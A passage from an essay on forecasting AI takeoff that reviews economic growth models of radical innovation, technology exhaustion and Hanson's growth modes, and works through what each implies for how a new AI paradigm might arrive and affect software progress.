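The example shows that such changes are possible, but not that AI developers will find one before building many useful intermediate systems. Yudkowsky himself said that training giant networks on large datasets follows a path somewhat closer to the one Christiano expects. Since then, AI companies have sold increasingly useful systems well short of AGI. The AI Futures Project put the revenue of leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year in late 2025, growing about fourfold annually. This supports Christiano's view of language models, but it provides little evidence about a different kind of system that developers have not yet made useful.

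In the earlier example, twenty refinements a year together add one order of magnitude to software efficiency. If there were also a 2% chance each year of a new paradigm worth five orders of magnitude, the long-run average would rise only from 1 to 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, and a twenty-year record would have about a two-in-three chance of containing no such event. A forecaster who fitted a line to a record without one would estimate the long-run average to within about 10%, and would usually predict the next year's progress very well.

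That forecaster could reasonably use the smooth model to plan a company's computing budget, or to estimate how capable the next few language models will be. But it would be a poor guide to takeoff if the new paradigm arrived. Software would then gain about six orders of magnitude in a year, rather than one order of magnitude, which is enough to cross Davidson's four-order gap within that year. In Davidson's simulations, the whole takeoff takes a median of about three years, even with automation.

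## Growth models with radical innovations that arrive at random

A growth rate combines how often discoveries happen with how much each one adds. Frequent small refinements can produce the same long-run average growth as one enormous discovery every few decades, and the growth law in takeoff models includes only that average. Economists also have models that represent frequency and size separately, in which each innovation arrives at a random time and raises productivity all at once.

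### The quality ladder

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published the best-known model of this kind in 1992, in *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction*. They did not fit this theoretical model to data. In its simplest form, one technology determines the productivity of the whole economy, and companies hire researchers to find a better version. More research raises the arrival rate of successes, μ, but each success arrives at a random time. Each success multiplies productivity by a fixed factor γ, the step, and productivity stays constant until the next success, a pattern economists call a quality ladder.

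A company that finds a better version has a monopoly until a rival finds the next one. If companies expect a lot of research in the future, they expect monopolies to be short, so they have less reason to do research now. When these incentives balance, research effort is constant and so is μ. Each innovation adds ln γ to the logarithm of productivity, and the expected number of innovations in t years is μt. Dividing the expected total by t gives

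average growth rate = μ × ln γ

An economy that takes an 8% step every four years on average has μ = 0.25 and γ = 1.08, and it grows by about 1.9% a year.

A forecaster could treat a new AI paradigm as one of these steps and choose its arrival rate and size separately. The same average growth can then come with very different risks. Suppose that a new paradigm has an arrival rate of 5% a year and makes AI software 100 times as good. The expected number of arrivals in ten years is 0.5, and each adds two orders of magnitude, so the average gain is one order of magnitude. That is the same as a steady tenfold rise over the decade. The probability of exactly n arrivals is

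P(n) = 0.5^n × e^(−0.5) / n!

This gives about a 61% chance of no gain, a 30% chance of a 100-fold gain and a 9% chance of a gain of 10,000-fold or more. A company that planned for the tenfold rise would be wrong by a factor of at least ten in every case.

The next table keeps the average at one order of magnitude per decade and changes the size of the step.

| Step | Arrivals per decade | Chance of no gain in a decade | Median gain | Standard deviation |
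|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26-fold | 10 | 0.005% | 10-fold | 0.3 OOMs |
| 10-fold | 1 | 37% | 10-fold | 1 OOM |
| 100-fold | 0.5 | 61% | None | 1.4 OOMs |
| 10,000-fold | 0.25 | 78% | None | 2 OOMs |

These are averages of logarithms. If we average productivity itself in the 100-fold case, the expected gain over the decade is e^(0.5 × 99), or about 3 × 10^21. Almost all of that comes from decades with around fifty arrivals, which practically never happen. A forecaster who reports an "expected" level of AI software should therefore say whether it averages the level itself or its logarithm.

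Language models underwent only one change on the scale of the transformer from 2012 to 2023. At the 95% confidence level, one event in eleven years is compatible with average rates from one every two years to about one every 400 years. The constant arrival rate is also an assumption, under which a new paradigm is just as likely next year whether the last one arrived yesterday or thirty years ago. If researchers look for new paradigms when the current one stalls, as Karnofsky suggests, the rate would have to rise as refinements slow down.

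Every step in the model is also the same proportional size and doesn't change the odds of the next one. This doesn't fit cases like superconductors, where the first ceramic was a modest improvement but led to much faster progress.

### Radical entrants and incremental incumbents

In most later models, the economy has many products, each with its own quality ladder, so national output can rise smoothly even if every innovation is abrupt. How smoothly AI software would improve depends on how many separate ladders it has. Improvements to data, training methods and chips might average out, but a new core learning algorithm could affect all AI systems at once.

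Acemoglu and Cao (2015), in *Innovation by entrants and incumbents*, use many product lines and two kinds of innovation. The incumbent, the company that makes the best version of a product, works on incremental improvements to it. Entrants attempt radical innovations that would replace the incumbent. The economy's growth rate has one term for each kind:

growth = incremental rate × (incremental step − 1) + radical rate × (radical step − 1)

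The step minus 1 appears here, instead of its logarithm, because the model averages quality itself over endlessly many products.

Incumbents in the model could attempt radical innovation but choose not to, for a reason the economist Kenneth Arrow identified. If a radical innovation triples a product's quality and therefore its profits, an entrant would gain three times the incumbent's present profits, while the incumbent would gain only twice its present profits, because it would lose the ones it already has. Entrants keep joining the search until the expected cost of success equals the full value of the new product, so an incumbent that tried would lose money.

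Acemoglu and Cao chose plausible numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate it from data. In their baseline, the economy grows by 2% a year, a radical innovation makes a product three times as good and an incremental one makes it 1.2 times as good. Entrants account for a third of growth. The arrival rates behind these figures imply that a given product has a radical innovation about once in 300 years and an incremental one about once in 15. (The paper's own figures of 15 years and nine months are these intervals multiplied by the 5% interest rate.)

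They also varied the size of the radical step, adjusting research productivity each time to keep growth at 2%. The table shows their results converted into arrival intervals in the same way.

| Radical innovation multiplies quality by | Average interval for one product | Entrants' share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 150 years | 34.0% |
| 3 | About 300 years | 33.3% |
| 4 | About 450 years | 33.2% |

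Making radical innovations rarer but larger barely changes the growth rate or the division between entrants and incumbents, so the size of radical innovations could not be inferred from data on either. Entrants' share is much more sensitive to the size of incremental innovations, and rises to 70% when each one improves quality by 10% instead of 20%. For comparison, Acemoglu and Cao cite studies of real industries in which new establishments account for about 25% of productivity growth.

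A higher rate of entry also gives incumbents less reason to improve their products, because they expect to lose their markets sooner. More entry can therefore reduce total growth, depending on how quickly the returns to incumbents' research diminish.

In AI, the incumbents would be the companies refining large language models, and an entrant would be a group with a different kind of system. Arrow's argument would then help explain why the largest companies might leave a new paradigm to outsiders. But several companies sell competing language models, and a company that ignores a promising alternative may lose its customers to a rival that pursues it. The growth model leaves out this competitive pressure because it has only one incumbent for each product.

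Another difference is that entrants inherit all of the incumbent's refinements, because the radical step multiplies the quality of the latest version. If an incumbent has made ten improvements of 20%, its product is about six times as good as its first version, and an entrant's product is immediately more than 18 times as good as that first version. A new AI paradigm might inherit chips, training data and practice environments from language models, but not the years of tuning to the transformer itself. Entrants in the model always start ahead, whereas Byrnes expects a new paradigm to start behind language models. Acemoglu and Cao acknowledge that real entrants may take a while to achieve the full gain, but they leave this delay out of the model.

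### Who makes the major advances

In *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations* (Akcigit and Kerr, 2018), established companies can do both internal and external innovation. Internal innovation improves a product the company already makes. External innovation lets it take over a product another company makes, and is the only way new companies can enter. In a 2010 version, Akcigit and Kerr called the two kinds exploitation and exploration.

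In the model, an external innovation has some probability of being radical, meaning a major advance that starts a new technology cluster and a wave of follow-on innovations. Otherwise it is one of the follow-ons. Akcigit and Kerr give the transistor as one example of a major advance. Such an advance raises a product's quality by an amount proportional to the average quality of all products in the economy, so it improves a low-quality product by a larger factor than a high-quality one.

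They fitted the model to US census and patent data on 23,927 companies that had obtained at least one patent between 1982 and 1997. They chose parameters that made simulated companies resemble the real ones in features such as growth, patenting and citations. The fitted model attributes growth to three sources:

| Source | Share of growth |
|---|---|
| Established companies improving their own products | 19.8% |
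| Established companies taking over other products | 54.5% |
| New companies | 25.7% |

Established companies therefore contribute about twice as much external innovation as entrants. This weakens the idea that replacements come mainly from outsiders, though it does not show who makes the largest advances. Smaller companies do have an advantage in making these. By the model's estimates, a major innovation costs a company at the 90th percentile of size 25% more than it costs the median innovative company. The difference in the patent data is real but small. The share of a company's patents in the top tenth averages about 10%, and it is 1.1 percentage points lower for a company with about 370 employees than for one with about 17.

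Akcigit and Kerr measure a patent's importance by how many later patents from other companies cite it. Patents that build mainly on other companies' work receive more of these citations than patents that build mainly on the company's own work, which supports the assumption that external innovations have larger effects. But "major" patents are defined as the top tenth by citations within each field and year, so their proportion is the same every year. The measure can be used to compare companies, but not to tell whether breakthroughs are becoming more frequent or larger, which a forecaster of AI paradigms would need to know.

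Clusters with follow-on work are closer to what people usually mean by a paradigm than a single step is. They also fit the history of the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, when the company was already very large. But a major advance in this model raises a product's quality without changing how that quality depends on other inputs, so in a takeoff model it would count as a large refinement.

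### Ideas as draws from a distribution

In all these models, the modeller chooses the size of a step. In another group of models, the size results from a search in which researchers try ideas of random productivity and the economy uses the best one found so far. Samuel Kortum introduced this approach to growth in 1997, and *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) generalised it.

After researchers have tried K ideas, the chance that the next one beats the record is about 1/K, as it is for a record temperature after K days in an unchanging climate. Jones shows that this holds for practically any continuous distribution of ideas, so the distribution has almost no effect on how often a new idea beats the record. It does determine how much better each new record is than the last.

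Kortum assumed a Pareto distribution, in which the probability that an idea is better than x is x^(−β). A smaller β means a thicker tail, so extremely good ideas are less rare. If a new idea beats the record, the chance that it does so by a factor of at least m is m^(−β), however good the old record was. The average step, measured in natural logarithms, is 1/β. If the number of ideas tried grows exponentially at rate g, records arrive at rate g, and

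average growth rate = g × (1/β) = g/β

This is Aghion and Howitt's formula again, with an arrival rate multiplied by the average logarithm of the step. The table shows how the thickness of the tail affects progress.

| β | Chance that a new record is at least 10 times the old | Records needed per OOM of progress, on average | Increase in ideas tried per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% | 0.6 | 1.8-fold |
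| 1 | 10% | 2.3 | 10-fold |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6.9 | 1,000-fold |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 23 | 10 billion-fold |

A few enormous finds account for most progress when the tail is thick, whereas with a thin tail progress is a long series of small improvements that get harder to find much faster.

### What this means for the growth law

Kortum's model also provides a foundation for the growth law in takeoff models. Apart from random variation, the best of K ideas has productivity Z = K^(1/β). If research R determines how many new ideas people try each year, then

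dZ/dt = (1/β) × R × Z^(1−β)

This is the first line of the growth law with λ = 1, and β is the same parameter in both. If doubling research less than doubles the number of useful trials, λ is below 1. In this interpretation, β controls both how quickly ideas become harder to find and how uneven progress is.

Forethought's median β of 0.25 would then imply extremely uneven progress. More than half of record-breaking ideas would make software at least ten times as good, and the geometric mean improvement would be about 55-fold. If software doubled every three months on average, as Davidson and Houlden estimate for recent years, records would come about every 17 months, with no progress in between. Progress would be similarly uneven for any β low enough to make it accelerate. With Forethought's other settings, r exceeds 1 only if β is below 0.3, and even at 0.3, half of all records are at least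 tenfold improvements.

AI software has progressed differently, because developers combine many ideas instead of keeping only the best one. A better way of marking token positions, a better rule for adjusting parameters and better data can each bring a modest gain, and these gains multiply. Kortum's model economy grows smoothly because it has many products, and AI software likewise has many parts that can improve separately. So an estimate of r is not enough to tell whether a field advances by refinements or by rare leaps, since the same value can describe both.

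### Thin tails and combinations

Jones was uneasy about having to assume a Pareto distribution, and he asked whether growth could continue with thinner tails. With an exponential distribution, better ideas become rare so quickly that the quality of the best of K ideas grows only with ln K. Each record improves on the last by the same absolute amount on average, so the proportional gains keep shrinking. Making the best idea ten times as good would require increasing the number of ideas from a million to 10^60.

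His answer is that new ideas are combinations of old ones, like recipes made from a set of ingredients. Each ingredient is either in a recipe or not, so N ingredients can make 2^N recipes. Twenty ingredients make about a million recipes, and 200 make about 10^60, so a tenfold increase in ingredients is enough for the tenfold improvement. Most recipes may be worthless, but the number of recipes grows fast enough to make up for that. If N grows exponentially, so does the productivity of the best recipe.

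Jones derives what happens with other distributions. The table lists them from the thickest tail to the thinnest and leaves out constants.

| Distribution | Best of K ideas grows with | If K grows exponentially | If K = 2^N and N grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | K^(1/β) | Steady growth | Growth rate keeps rising |
| Lognormal | e^√(ln K) | Growth slows | Growth rate keeps rising |
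| Exponential | ln K | Growth slows | Steady growth |
| Normal | √(ln K) | Growth slows | Steady growth, at half the exponential's rate |
| Gompertz | ln(ln K) | Growth almost stops | Growth slows |

The same burst of research could therefore have very different results. Suppose automated researchers increase the total number of ideas ever tried from a million to 100 million. With a Pareto tail, the best idea becomes about 100 times as good if β = 1 and 4.6 times as good if β = 3. With an exponential tail, it improves by only a third, unless the researchers also find new ingredients and can search the combinations efficiently.

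Jones's model limits how fast researchers can add ingredients, but it assumes that when they add one, they learn the productivity of every recipe that contains it. Adding the 21st ingredient creates about a million new recipes, and adding the 201st creates about 10^60. Real researchers would need a theory, or an easy way to rule out most combinations without testing them.

Patents and publications provide some evidence about the tail. In Kortum's model, a constant flow of valuable ideas, say 40,000 a year in 1915, 1950 and 1985, is enough for steady growth, because each idea is a large proportional improvement. In Jones's version the improvements are small, so steady growth needs an exponentially rising flow of ideas. Jones reports that the yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which favours thin tails and combinations. The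 evidence is limited because patents don't all represent the same amount of progress, and companies may now patent ideas that they would once have kept secret or ignored.

The sizes of past AI innovations look more like draws from a thick-tailed distribution, since two changes account for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. But two changes are too few to estimate that distribution.

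### A new paradigm as a draw or an ingredient

In Kortum's model, a new AI paradigm would be an idea drawn from the far tail of the distribution. Because the draws are independent, finding an excellent idea doesn't help researchers decide where to look next. But a real paradigm guides later research. After neural networks succeeded at recognising images, researchers tried related methods on speech, text and games, and many of those worked. To represent this, the model would have to shift the distribution after the discovery. Jones keeps one fixed distribution for all past and future technologies, though he notes that it would be easy to let it shift, as Kortum's model allows.

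A new paradigm might instead be an ingredient in Jones's model. This fits the way one discovery makes others possible. For example, nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone and the semiconductor. But all of Jones's ingredients are equally important, so none is worth more than all the refinements of the previous decade. With an exponential tail and 200 ingredients, one more makes the best recipe about 0.5% better on average.

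Like the quality ladders, both models also rank every idea on a single scale. A method with a steeper scaling curve might only match the old one at today's compute. In Kortum's model, researchers who tried it today would set it aside for good, since only a new draw can break the record. In reality, they could return to it once compute had grown. Researchers had worked on neural networks for decades before AlexNet, and by the time AlexNet appeared, developers had far more computing power and data to train them.

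## Growth models in which technologies are exhausted and replaced

In the quality-ladder models, a radical innovation beats the old technology as soon as it is invented. Young (1993), in *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing*, objects that most new technologies start out broadly inferior and can compete only in a few specialised uses. James Watt greatly improved the steam engine in 1765, but people still used it mainly to pump water out of mines. It became a general source of power only after John Wilkinson's 1776 machine for boring accurate cylinders and William Murdock's 1781 gears for turning the piston's motion into rotation. As late as 1869, waterwheels and turbines supplied 48.2% of the primary power in American manufacturing.

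Young is just as critical of older models of learning by doing, in which producers keep improving indefinitely through practice. People have always produced goods, so those models imply fairly steady progress throughout history. But for millennia Europeans used a harness that strangled their horses, until the Avars brought a better one in the sixth century. Young concludes that producers can learn only a limited amount from practising with any one technology, and that they keep learning only if someone keeps inventing new ones.

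### Bounded learning

Young arranges all possible goods along a line in order of sophistication, s. N is the most advanced good that anyone has invented, and T is the most advanced good that producers have completely mastered. Apart from a constant, the labour needed to make one unit is

e^(−s) for mastered goods (s up to T)

e^(s−2T) for goods between T and N

Buyers value all goods equally, so a good that needs less labour is a better technology. Among mastered goods, the more sophisticated ones need less labour. Beyond T, more sophisticated goods need more labour, and the labour curves on either side of T mirror each other. So a good that will eventually need a tenth as much labour as today's best mastered good needs ten times as much when it is invented.

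Two equations determine how learning and invention proceed:

dT/dt = ψ × (labour making goods between T and N)

dN/dt = (labour in research) / a_R

Here ψ is how fast each worker learns, and a_R is the labour needed for an invention. Workers learn nothing from making mastered goods. If invention stops, T reaches N and learning stops too.

With L workers who discount the future at rate ρ, nobody invents anything if a_R ≥ L/ρ. Growth is then zero, however fast people learn. In a very large market, inventors instead run so far ahead of practice that nobody can yet sell the newest goods at a profit. Half of manufacturing labour then makes goods that producers haven't mastered. Since T and N grow at the same rate g in the long run, this gives

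g = ψL / (2 + ψ × a_R)

Subsidising research would not raise this growth rate, because the economy already has more inventions than it can use. Even if inventions cost nothing, growth could not exceed ψL/2. Young's example of an invention ahead of its time is Charles Babbage's analytical engine, a mechanical computer designed around 1832 that needed more precise parts than craftsmen could then make.

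Applied to AI research, this model separates thinking of new kinds of system from the practical work of making them perform well, which the growth law combines in S. If AI only made it easier to think of new kinds of system, progress would soon reach the limit set by learning. AI that also did the practical work would raise that limit by adding to L.

Young assumes that experience with any unmastered good helps equally with all the others. *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1994) instead assumes that people lose part of their expertise when they switch technologies, and lose more when the new one is very different. A highly skilled producer may therefore never switch, and so stop growing, while an unskilled one with little to lose switches repeatedly and overtakes it. The companies that are best at training transformers would likewise lose skill by switching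 to a new paradigm, which gives them another reason to leave it to outsiders, besides the loss of existing profits in Arrow's argument.

How much skill carries over from one technology to the next is an empirical question. Experience in running large computing clusters would probably help with many kinds of AI, while knowledge of how to tune a transformer might not. Some evidence suggests that learning within a technology is bounded. Young cites a 1991 study of 50 years of British steel rail production, which found no significant learning in the last 25 years.

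### When refinement stops paying

Young's inventors work only on new goods, and refinement is a by-product of production. In other models, researchers choose between inventing and refining. Jovanovic and Rob (1990) model this choice in *Long Waves and Short Waves* with only two parameters. One describes researchers' beliefs about what exploration might find, and the other is the cost of a new discovery relative to the cost of refining an old one.

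The longer it takes to find a new technology, the more reason researchers have to keep refining the current one. Suppose the first refinement takes a month and improves the technology by 20%, and each later refinement also takes a month but gives half the gain of the one before. A search for a new technology takes ten months and brings an average gain of 40%, or 4% a month. A researcher who compares gains per month will make three refinements (20%, 10% and 5%) and then start searching, because the fourth would add only 2.5%. If the search takes 20 months, its return falls to 2% a month and the fourth refinement becomes worthwhile. This simplified calculation ignores the refinements that a new technology would make possible, which are a reason to search earlier.

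Only the relative cost of major discovery and refinement matters in Jovanovic and Rob's model, so AI that made both ten times cheaper should leave the balance between them roughly unchanged. AI that made only refinement cheaper would prolong the work on each technology and make major discoveries rarer relative to refinements.

*Technological Opportunity and Growth* (Olsson, 2005) describes exhaustion geometrically. Each idea is a point in a space, and researchers create new ideas by combining existing ones, which puts the new point between the old ones. If three known ideas form the corners of a triangle, combinations can fill in the triangle but never get outside it. The unfilled part is technological opportunity, which researchers can exhaust in the short run. A discovery outside the triangle renews this opportunity, because researchers can combine the discovery with everything they already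 know.

The timing depends on profits. In an earlier paper, Olsson (2001), in *Why Does Technology Advance in Cycles?*, argued that drastic innovations are costly and risky, so they are worth attempting only when incremental ones have almost run out. In words, researchers switch when

expected return on a drastic innovation − its cost > profit from the next incremental one

As opportunity shrinks, the right-hand side falls towards zero, and economic growth falls with it. Olsson reports some empirical evidence that drastic innovation tends to be more intense when growth is poor. Karnofsky suggested a similar mechanism for AI, in which researchers look for new paradigms when the current one stalls.

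The two kinds of innovation alternate sharply because of a linearity assumption, under which all researchers do one kind of work at a time. But AI companies and universities do both at once. A forecaster who found the mechanism plausible could therefore let the arrival rate of new paradigms rise gradually as refinement slows, instead of keeping it at zero until refinement ends.

*Technological opportunity, long-run growth, and convergence* puts opportunity into a more standard growth model. Incremental innovations raise productivity and use up opportunity, while radical ones restore opportunity and do nothing directly for productivity:

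change in opportunity = renewal by radical innovations − depletion by incremental ones

Steady long-run growth requires the returns to radical innovation to be at least as large as the returns to incremental innovation. For example, if each doubling of research doubled the flow of refinements but raised the flow of radical innovations only 1.5-fold, ten doublings would speed up depletion about 1,000-fold and renewal only 58-fold. With these returns, automated research would bring very rapid progress for a while and then run out of things to refine. Forethought's ceiling on software efficiency acts like a stock of opportunities that research can deplete but not renew.

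*Research cycles* (Bramoullé and Saint-Paul, 2010) models scientists who seek recognition from other scientists rather than profit. They divide their effort between improving existing fields and inventing new ones. Founding a field brings little recognition if nobody else comes to work in it, so each scientist's choice depends on what the others do. In one of the model's two regimes, scientists invent new fields constantly and research settles into a steady state. In the other, periods when scientists invent new fields alternate with periods when they improve existing ones.

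Bramoullé and Saint-Paul present the cyclical regime as a rigorous foundation for Kuhn's theory. In a 2006 version, they add that the dynamics can be indeterminate, meaning that the same starting conditions can lead to more than one future path. Even a forecaster who knew every parameter could not then work out when the next field would begin. It's unclear how far any of this applies to automated researchers, whose employers would choose what they work on and mostly wouldn't reward them with reputation.

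### Complements and initial slumps

Some technologies are important because many others depend on them. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) defines a general purpose technology by three properties: many industries use it, it has the potential to keep improving, and improvements to it make research in those industries more productive. (Economists abbreviate the term to GPT, which is unrelated to the name of OpenAI's models.) The paper's main examples are the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors.

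The last property creates a coordination problem. A better motor is worth developing only if factories will redesign their machines around it, and the redesign is worthwhile only if the motor will improve. If the two sides deal with each other only through ordinary market transactions, both will innovate "too little, too late".

Helpman and Trajtenberg (1994), in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, show that a new general purpose technology can slow the economy down at first. The technology has little effect on output until enough complementary inputs exist. During this first phase, output and productivity grow slowly or even fall. Growth picks up only in the second phase, and the cycle begins again when the next technology appears.

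The slump occurs because building complements for a new technology diverts workers from production. For example, an economy might have 100 workers who each produce one unit a year, and a new technology that will triple their output after 100 worker-years spent building complements. If 20 people do this work, output falls to 80 units for five years and then jumps to 300. If only five people do it, output falls to just 95 units but stays there for 20 years. In either case, an observer who judged the technology by total output would consider it a failure until the complements were nearly finished.

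Industries don't all adopt a technology at the same time. *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, a later paper by Helpman and Trajtenberg, models sectors adopting one after another. This produces a series of these two-phase cycles that ends in a spell of sustained growth.

The historical evidence fits the pattern loosely. In *General purpose technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) date the electrification of the United States from 1894 to 1930 and the era of information technology from 1971 onwards. They find that productivity growth tended to be lower in these two eras than at other times, and that the slowdown was stronger with information technology. They consider information technology the more revolutionary of the two, although electricity spread more broadly. Two eras are a very small sample, and many other things affected productivity during those decades.

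In these models, a new AI paradigm can begin badly for two reasons. In Young's model, the technology performs poorly because nobody has learned to use it well. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's, it may already be better than the old one, but people have to stop producing to build what it needs. Similarly, if an AI company moved a fifth of its researchers from language models to a new kind of system, its measured progress would slow until the new system caught up. But in the growth law, all research raises S immediately, so such a move cannot cause a slump.

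How long the poor start lasts depends on how much complementary work is needed and who does it. People took years to build the software tools, training environments and suitable chips for deep learning. Automated researchers might build the software for a new paradigm in weeks, though new chips would still take time to manufacture. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to need very little of this work, which is one reason he expects such a short interval between its first impressive results and superintelligence.

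A technology that starts out worse than the existing one also needs someone to pay for it until it improves. Mines paid for early steam engines, and customers on short routes paid for early steamships. Steamships dominated those routes by 1850, more than thirty years before they displaced sailing ships everywhere. A new AI paradigm without such early customers would depend on patient funders, and could remain undeveloped even if it had far more potential than language models.

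### More combinations than anyone can test

In Olsson's model, researchers eventually run out of combinations. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, starts from the same idea, that new ideas are rearrangements of old ones, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. His analogy is an agricultural research station that breeds new plants by cross-pollinating existing varieties. Each successful new variety can then be crossed with all the others, so the supply of possible crosses keeps growing. With N ideas, the number of possible pairs is

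N × (N − 1) / 2

One hundred ideas form 4,950 possible pairs, and 1,000 form almost 500,000. If one pair in a hundred produces a useful new idea, and researchers test every new pair in each round, 100 ideas become about 150 after one round, 620 after four and 21,000 after six.

No research station could keep up with this, since the sixth round alone requires almost two million tests. If researchers can test only 10,000 pairs a round, they gain 100 ideas a round once they reach that limit, however many untested pairs accumulate. Weitzman concludes that growth is ultimately limited less by the ability to generate new ideas than by the ability to process an abundance of potential ones into usable form. *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) extends his framework by making research spending a decision within the model.

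In Weitzman's model, the main constraint is finding out which combinations are valuable, whereas Jones assumes this step is unconstrained. This matters for automated research because AI that proposes millions of new designs adds little if each design still needs a large training run. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would depend on how many runs those chips can support, as in the cases where Whitfill and Wu find that compute limits research.

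Better judgment would relax this limit. In a batch of 10,000 untested pairs, 100 are useful and 9,900 are not. If an AI system could recognise 99% of the useless ones without testing them, only 199 pairs would remain, and about half of those would succeed. 10,000 tests could then produce about 5,000 useful ideas instead of 100. Research taste in the AI Futures Model is roughly this ability. It would also help to find a new paradigm that combines two familiar ideas for the first time, provided the system didn't reject the pair for looking unlike anything that had worked before.

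### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) applies the idea of successive technologies to all of human history. The revised version of May 2000 uses 54 estimates of world output, from two million years BC to the present. Open Philanthropy credits Hanson as the first to study output over such a long period, since earlier researchers had used population.

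He describes this history as a few growth modes. Each mode grows exponentially at its own constant rate, and a faster one eventually takes over from a slower one. A sum of four exponentials fits the data with an average error of 1.8%. His preferred version needs only three, because it combines an old mode x and a new mode y with a formula that allows transitions to be sudden or gradual:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

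When a is large, the new mode substitutes for the old one and takes over quickly, but when a is close to zero, the two complement each other and the transition is slow. This version has an average error of 1.7%. The table gives its results and includes the growth of animal brains as an earlier point of comparison.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the larger part |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC |
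| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

The industrial figure is shorter than the roughly 15 years the world economy took to double, because in the fit the industrial transition is only half complete. Overall growth is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. For the new mode's weight to rise from 10% to 90%, y/x has to grow by a factor of 81^(1/a). For farming, the fitted a of 2.4 makes this a factor of about 6, which takes roughly 2,400 years at farming's growth rate. For industry, the fitted a of 0.094 makes it about 10^20, which takes more than four centuries.

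A new AI paradigm would be more like the arrival of farming if it did the same tasks as language models and competed with them for the same chips, and more like the arrival of industry if it worked mainly alongside them.

A new mode can also exist for a long time before it affects total output. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when the world economy was doubling about once a century. Hanson tentatively suggests that the spread of scientific knowledge through networks of specialists was the new mode growing inside the old economy. If he is right, someone watching only world output in 1750 would have missed the most useful evidence about its future.

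Each mode in the table grew between about 140 and 250 times faster than the one before. Hanson calculates that if the next transition resembles one of the earlier ones, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He calls this a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast rate, but it looks precise only because the sample is small. When he applies the same method to the sum of four exponentials, which fits the data almost as well, the next doubling time is anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years.

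One of the three ratios also compares brains with economies. If we use only the two transitions within human history, and assume that the logarithms of such ratios are normally distributed, the standard 95% prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from about an hour and a half to seven years. That range includes the possibility that growth does not accelerate.

The early data are also sparse. The growth rate for hunting rests largely on estimates of about 10,000 people in two million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. Those two estimates alone imply a doubling every 220,000 years, very close to the fitted rate.

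Hanson checked his models by fitting them to data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the industrial transition in 2060. The first result is impressive, but industrial growth was already well under way in 1900, and predicting how an existing transition will continue is much easier than predicting a mode that nobody has seen. When Hanson estimates the date of the next transition from how much output grew in each earlier mode, he gets two dates that had already passed, 1976 and 1996. Other assumptions give dates from 2067 to 2120. In the December 2000 version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

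It is also possible that there were no separate modes. *A note on historical economic growth* observes that the much faster growth since the Industrial Revolution could reflect either a new mode or continuous acceleration. Hanson's best fit for continuous acceleration has an average error of 10%, far worse than his own models, and predicts infinite output in 2004. However, that curve has far fewer parameters than his preferred version, which has eight, so it would fit less well even if both descriptions were equally sound. Which description is right matters for takeoff models because the growth law can produce continuous acceleration with fixed parameters, but each new mode needs new ones.

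### Returns within and across technologies

Most of these models assume that improving a given technology gets harder. Whether progress in general gets harder depends on what happens when a new technology replaces it. The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, who divide growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

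The density of computer chips has doubled at a fairly regular pace, a pattern known as Moore's law. According to Bloom and colleagues, maintaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. This amounts to halving about every ten years for roughly four decades.

We could count this as a decline within one technology, the silicon chip, in which case it isn't evidence about a replacement for silicon. We could also count it as a decline across the many manufacturing techniques that engineers have used to make the chip, none of which restored the productivity of the early 1970s.

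Bloom and colleagues find declining research productivity at several levels of aggregation, and Kortum's 1997 paper, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, cites earlier evidence that patents per researcher have fallen worldwide. If each new technology had fully restored research productivity, productivity would have risen and fallen without a lasting decline. Replacements since the 1970s have therefore been too rare or too small to offset the decline within each technology. But Open Philanthropy notes that earlier slowdowns each ended with a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. Bursts that rare may not appear in fifty years of data.

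The difference can be very large. Suppose each technology in a series allows five doublings in performance. The first doubling takes 1 unit of research and each later one takes twice as much as the last, so the first technology takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 units. The table shows the total for five technologies, not counting the effort of finding them.

| What a doubling costs when a new technology begins | First 5 doublings | All 25 doublings |
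|---|---|---|
| 1 unit again | 31 units | 155 units |
| Twice what the previous technology's first doubling cost | 31 units | 961 units |
| Twice what the previous technology's last doubling cost | 31 units | 33.6 million units |

Within the first technology, performance doubles about once each time cumulative research doubles, so r is about 1. If the research needed for each doubling then falls back to 1 unit, another 31 units produce five more doublings of performance while cumulative research doubles only once, so r is 5 over that stretch. If the research needed keeps rising instead, r stays at about 1. A forecaster with data only on the first technology would see the same five doublings from the same amount of research in every case.

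## Ways to put a paradigm change into a takeoff model

Forecasters can borrow parts of the economists' models, such as a random arrival date or a fresh stock of opportunities. They can't attach a whole one to a takeoff model unchanged, because it describes an entire economy. The table lists six ways to include a new paradigm, from least to most explicit.

| Construction | What the forecaster changes | What the forecaster has to supply |
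|---|---|---|
| Adjustment by hand | The final probabilities | A judgment of how wrong the model is |
| Several weighted models | Nothing inside any model | A weight for each model |
| Jump in software | The level of S, once | The date and size of the jump |
| New value per doubling | How much ability each doubling of S adds | The date and the new value |
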